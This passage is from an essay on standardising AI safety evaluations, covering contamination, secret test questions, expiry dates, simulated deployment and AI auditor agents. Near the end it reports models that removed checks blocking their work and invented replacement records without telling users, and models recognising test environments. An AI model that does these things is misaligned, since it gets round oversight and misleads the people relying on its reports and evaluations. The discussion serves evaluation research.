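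The oldest objection is that developers train models on whatever a standards body publishes, either deliberately or by collecting it from the internet. This already affects capability tests. OpenAI built a new version of ExploitBench because of concerns that models had encountered the older software flaws in training. Phone makers can also tune their devices to a published test, but a language model's training data may include the test questions by accident.

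Another objection is that engineers have no special authority to set a pass mark for safety. In radio, members argued over γ, but a low value only meant slower downloads. Whether it is acceptable for a model to help one attacker in a thousand depends on what the attacker wants, how much the help adds to what they could find with a search engine, and how many legitimate users a stricter model would turn away. Experiments can inform that decision. A standards body can specify the measurement and leave the pass mark to legislators or regulators.

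Doubters also expect consensus to settle on the least demanding option. RAN4 came close to this when it based γ on the weakest acceptable result. The network's eight points are also undemanding, since a careful evaluator could satisfy all of them without changing much. Developers that helped write a misuse test would share an interest in allowing few attempts per request. The risk is greatest when passing depends on one number. If the laboratories had to report results for one, ten and a hundred attempts, a developer would gain less from arguing for ten.

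*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) makes a more fundamental criticism, that fixed benchmarks, combined scores and one-off success criteria increasingly obscure how AI systems behave. It treats evaluation as a continuing control on systems that use tools and change over time, rather than a final check before release. On that view, a committee could agree on an excellent test and still be standardising the wrong activity. The objection is strongest for conduct, where a model's behaviour depends on its tools and surroundings, and weaker for a narrow capability such as exploiting a known flaw.

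### Secret questions, expiry dates and rolling revision

Most proposals for keeping a public standard useful separate the method from the questions. A standards body would publish how to draw up, run and score a test, while a trusted laboratory would keep the questions private. The network recommends keeping questions or answers private to reduce contamination, and NIST's new testing programme already withholds its data.

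Keeping test questions secret prevents outsiders from checking whether a question is ambiguous or its official answer is wrong. Secrecy is also hard to maintain because most leading models run on their developers' own servers, so a laboratory that tests such a model reveals the questions to its developer unless the two agree on a way to prevent this. Most importantly, secrecy only protects against training on the questions. A model can still recognize that a simulated office is artificial from its implausible emails and conveniently placed passwords, even if that office never appeared in its training data.

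An expiry date would deal with some of this. OpenAI dated its new set of flaws June to August 2026, so readers can compare those dates with a model's training cutoff. A standard could also give each set a last date of use, or retire it after a certain number of tests. Conduct tests may be useful for only one generation of models. OpenAI says that test environments that looked realistic to one generation may be easily recognisable to the next.

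Retired questions could then become public, so that critics could check them and laboratories could practise on them. ISO/IEC's procedures are too slow to replace questions this often, because every revision is a new project, so the standard would need to refer to a separate register that a laboratory could update in weeks. The network's guide suggests version numbers in which the first digit changes when evaluators redesign the test, the second when they add or adjust something, and the third when they fix an error.

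Frequently replacing questions makes it harder to track progress. If this year's models score 85 per cent on new questions and last year's scored 85 per cent on old ones, the models may have improved while the questions got harder. Laboratories can reduce this problem by testing the same model on both old and new questions. When OpenAI updated some of its alignment tests in September 2026, it published GPT-6 Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. The frozen model in the illustration would serve the same purpose, although an old model may score so badly on hard new questions that its results are no longer very useful.

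Some developers are also moving away from written scenarios. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a 2026 paper from OpenAI, describes replaying past user conversations with a new model to estimate how often it will misbehave after release. In these replays, unlike in traditional evaluations, models showed signs of believing they were being tested about as often as in real use. The method suits a developer better than a standards body because only the developer has the conversations, and privacy rules limit whom it can share them with. For agents, a second model has to imitate the tools, and inconsistencies in its responses can still reveal to the agent that it is in a simulation.

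OpenAI also uses AI agents as auditors. They change a model's tasks and surroundings, and adapt their next attempt to its response. The auditors have found models that removed checks blocking their work and invented replacements for lost records without telling the user. Two such audits will rarely follow the same steps, so members could standardise the auditor's budget, access and reporting, but not the questions. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic is also making its tests more realistic, with scenarios based on real internal transcripts. Anthropic cautions that its models may still recognise tests more often than its researchers can detect, and plans to keep using other evidence alongside these tests.
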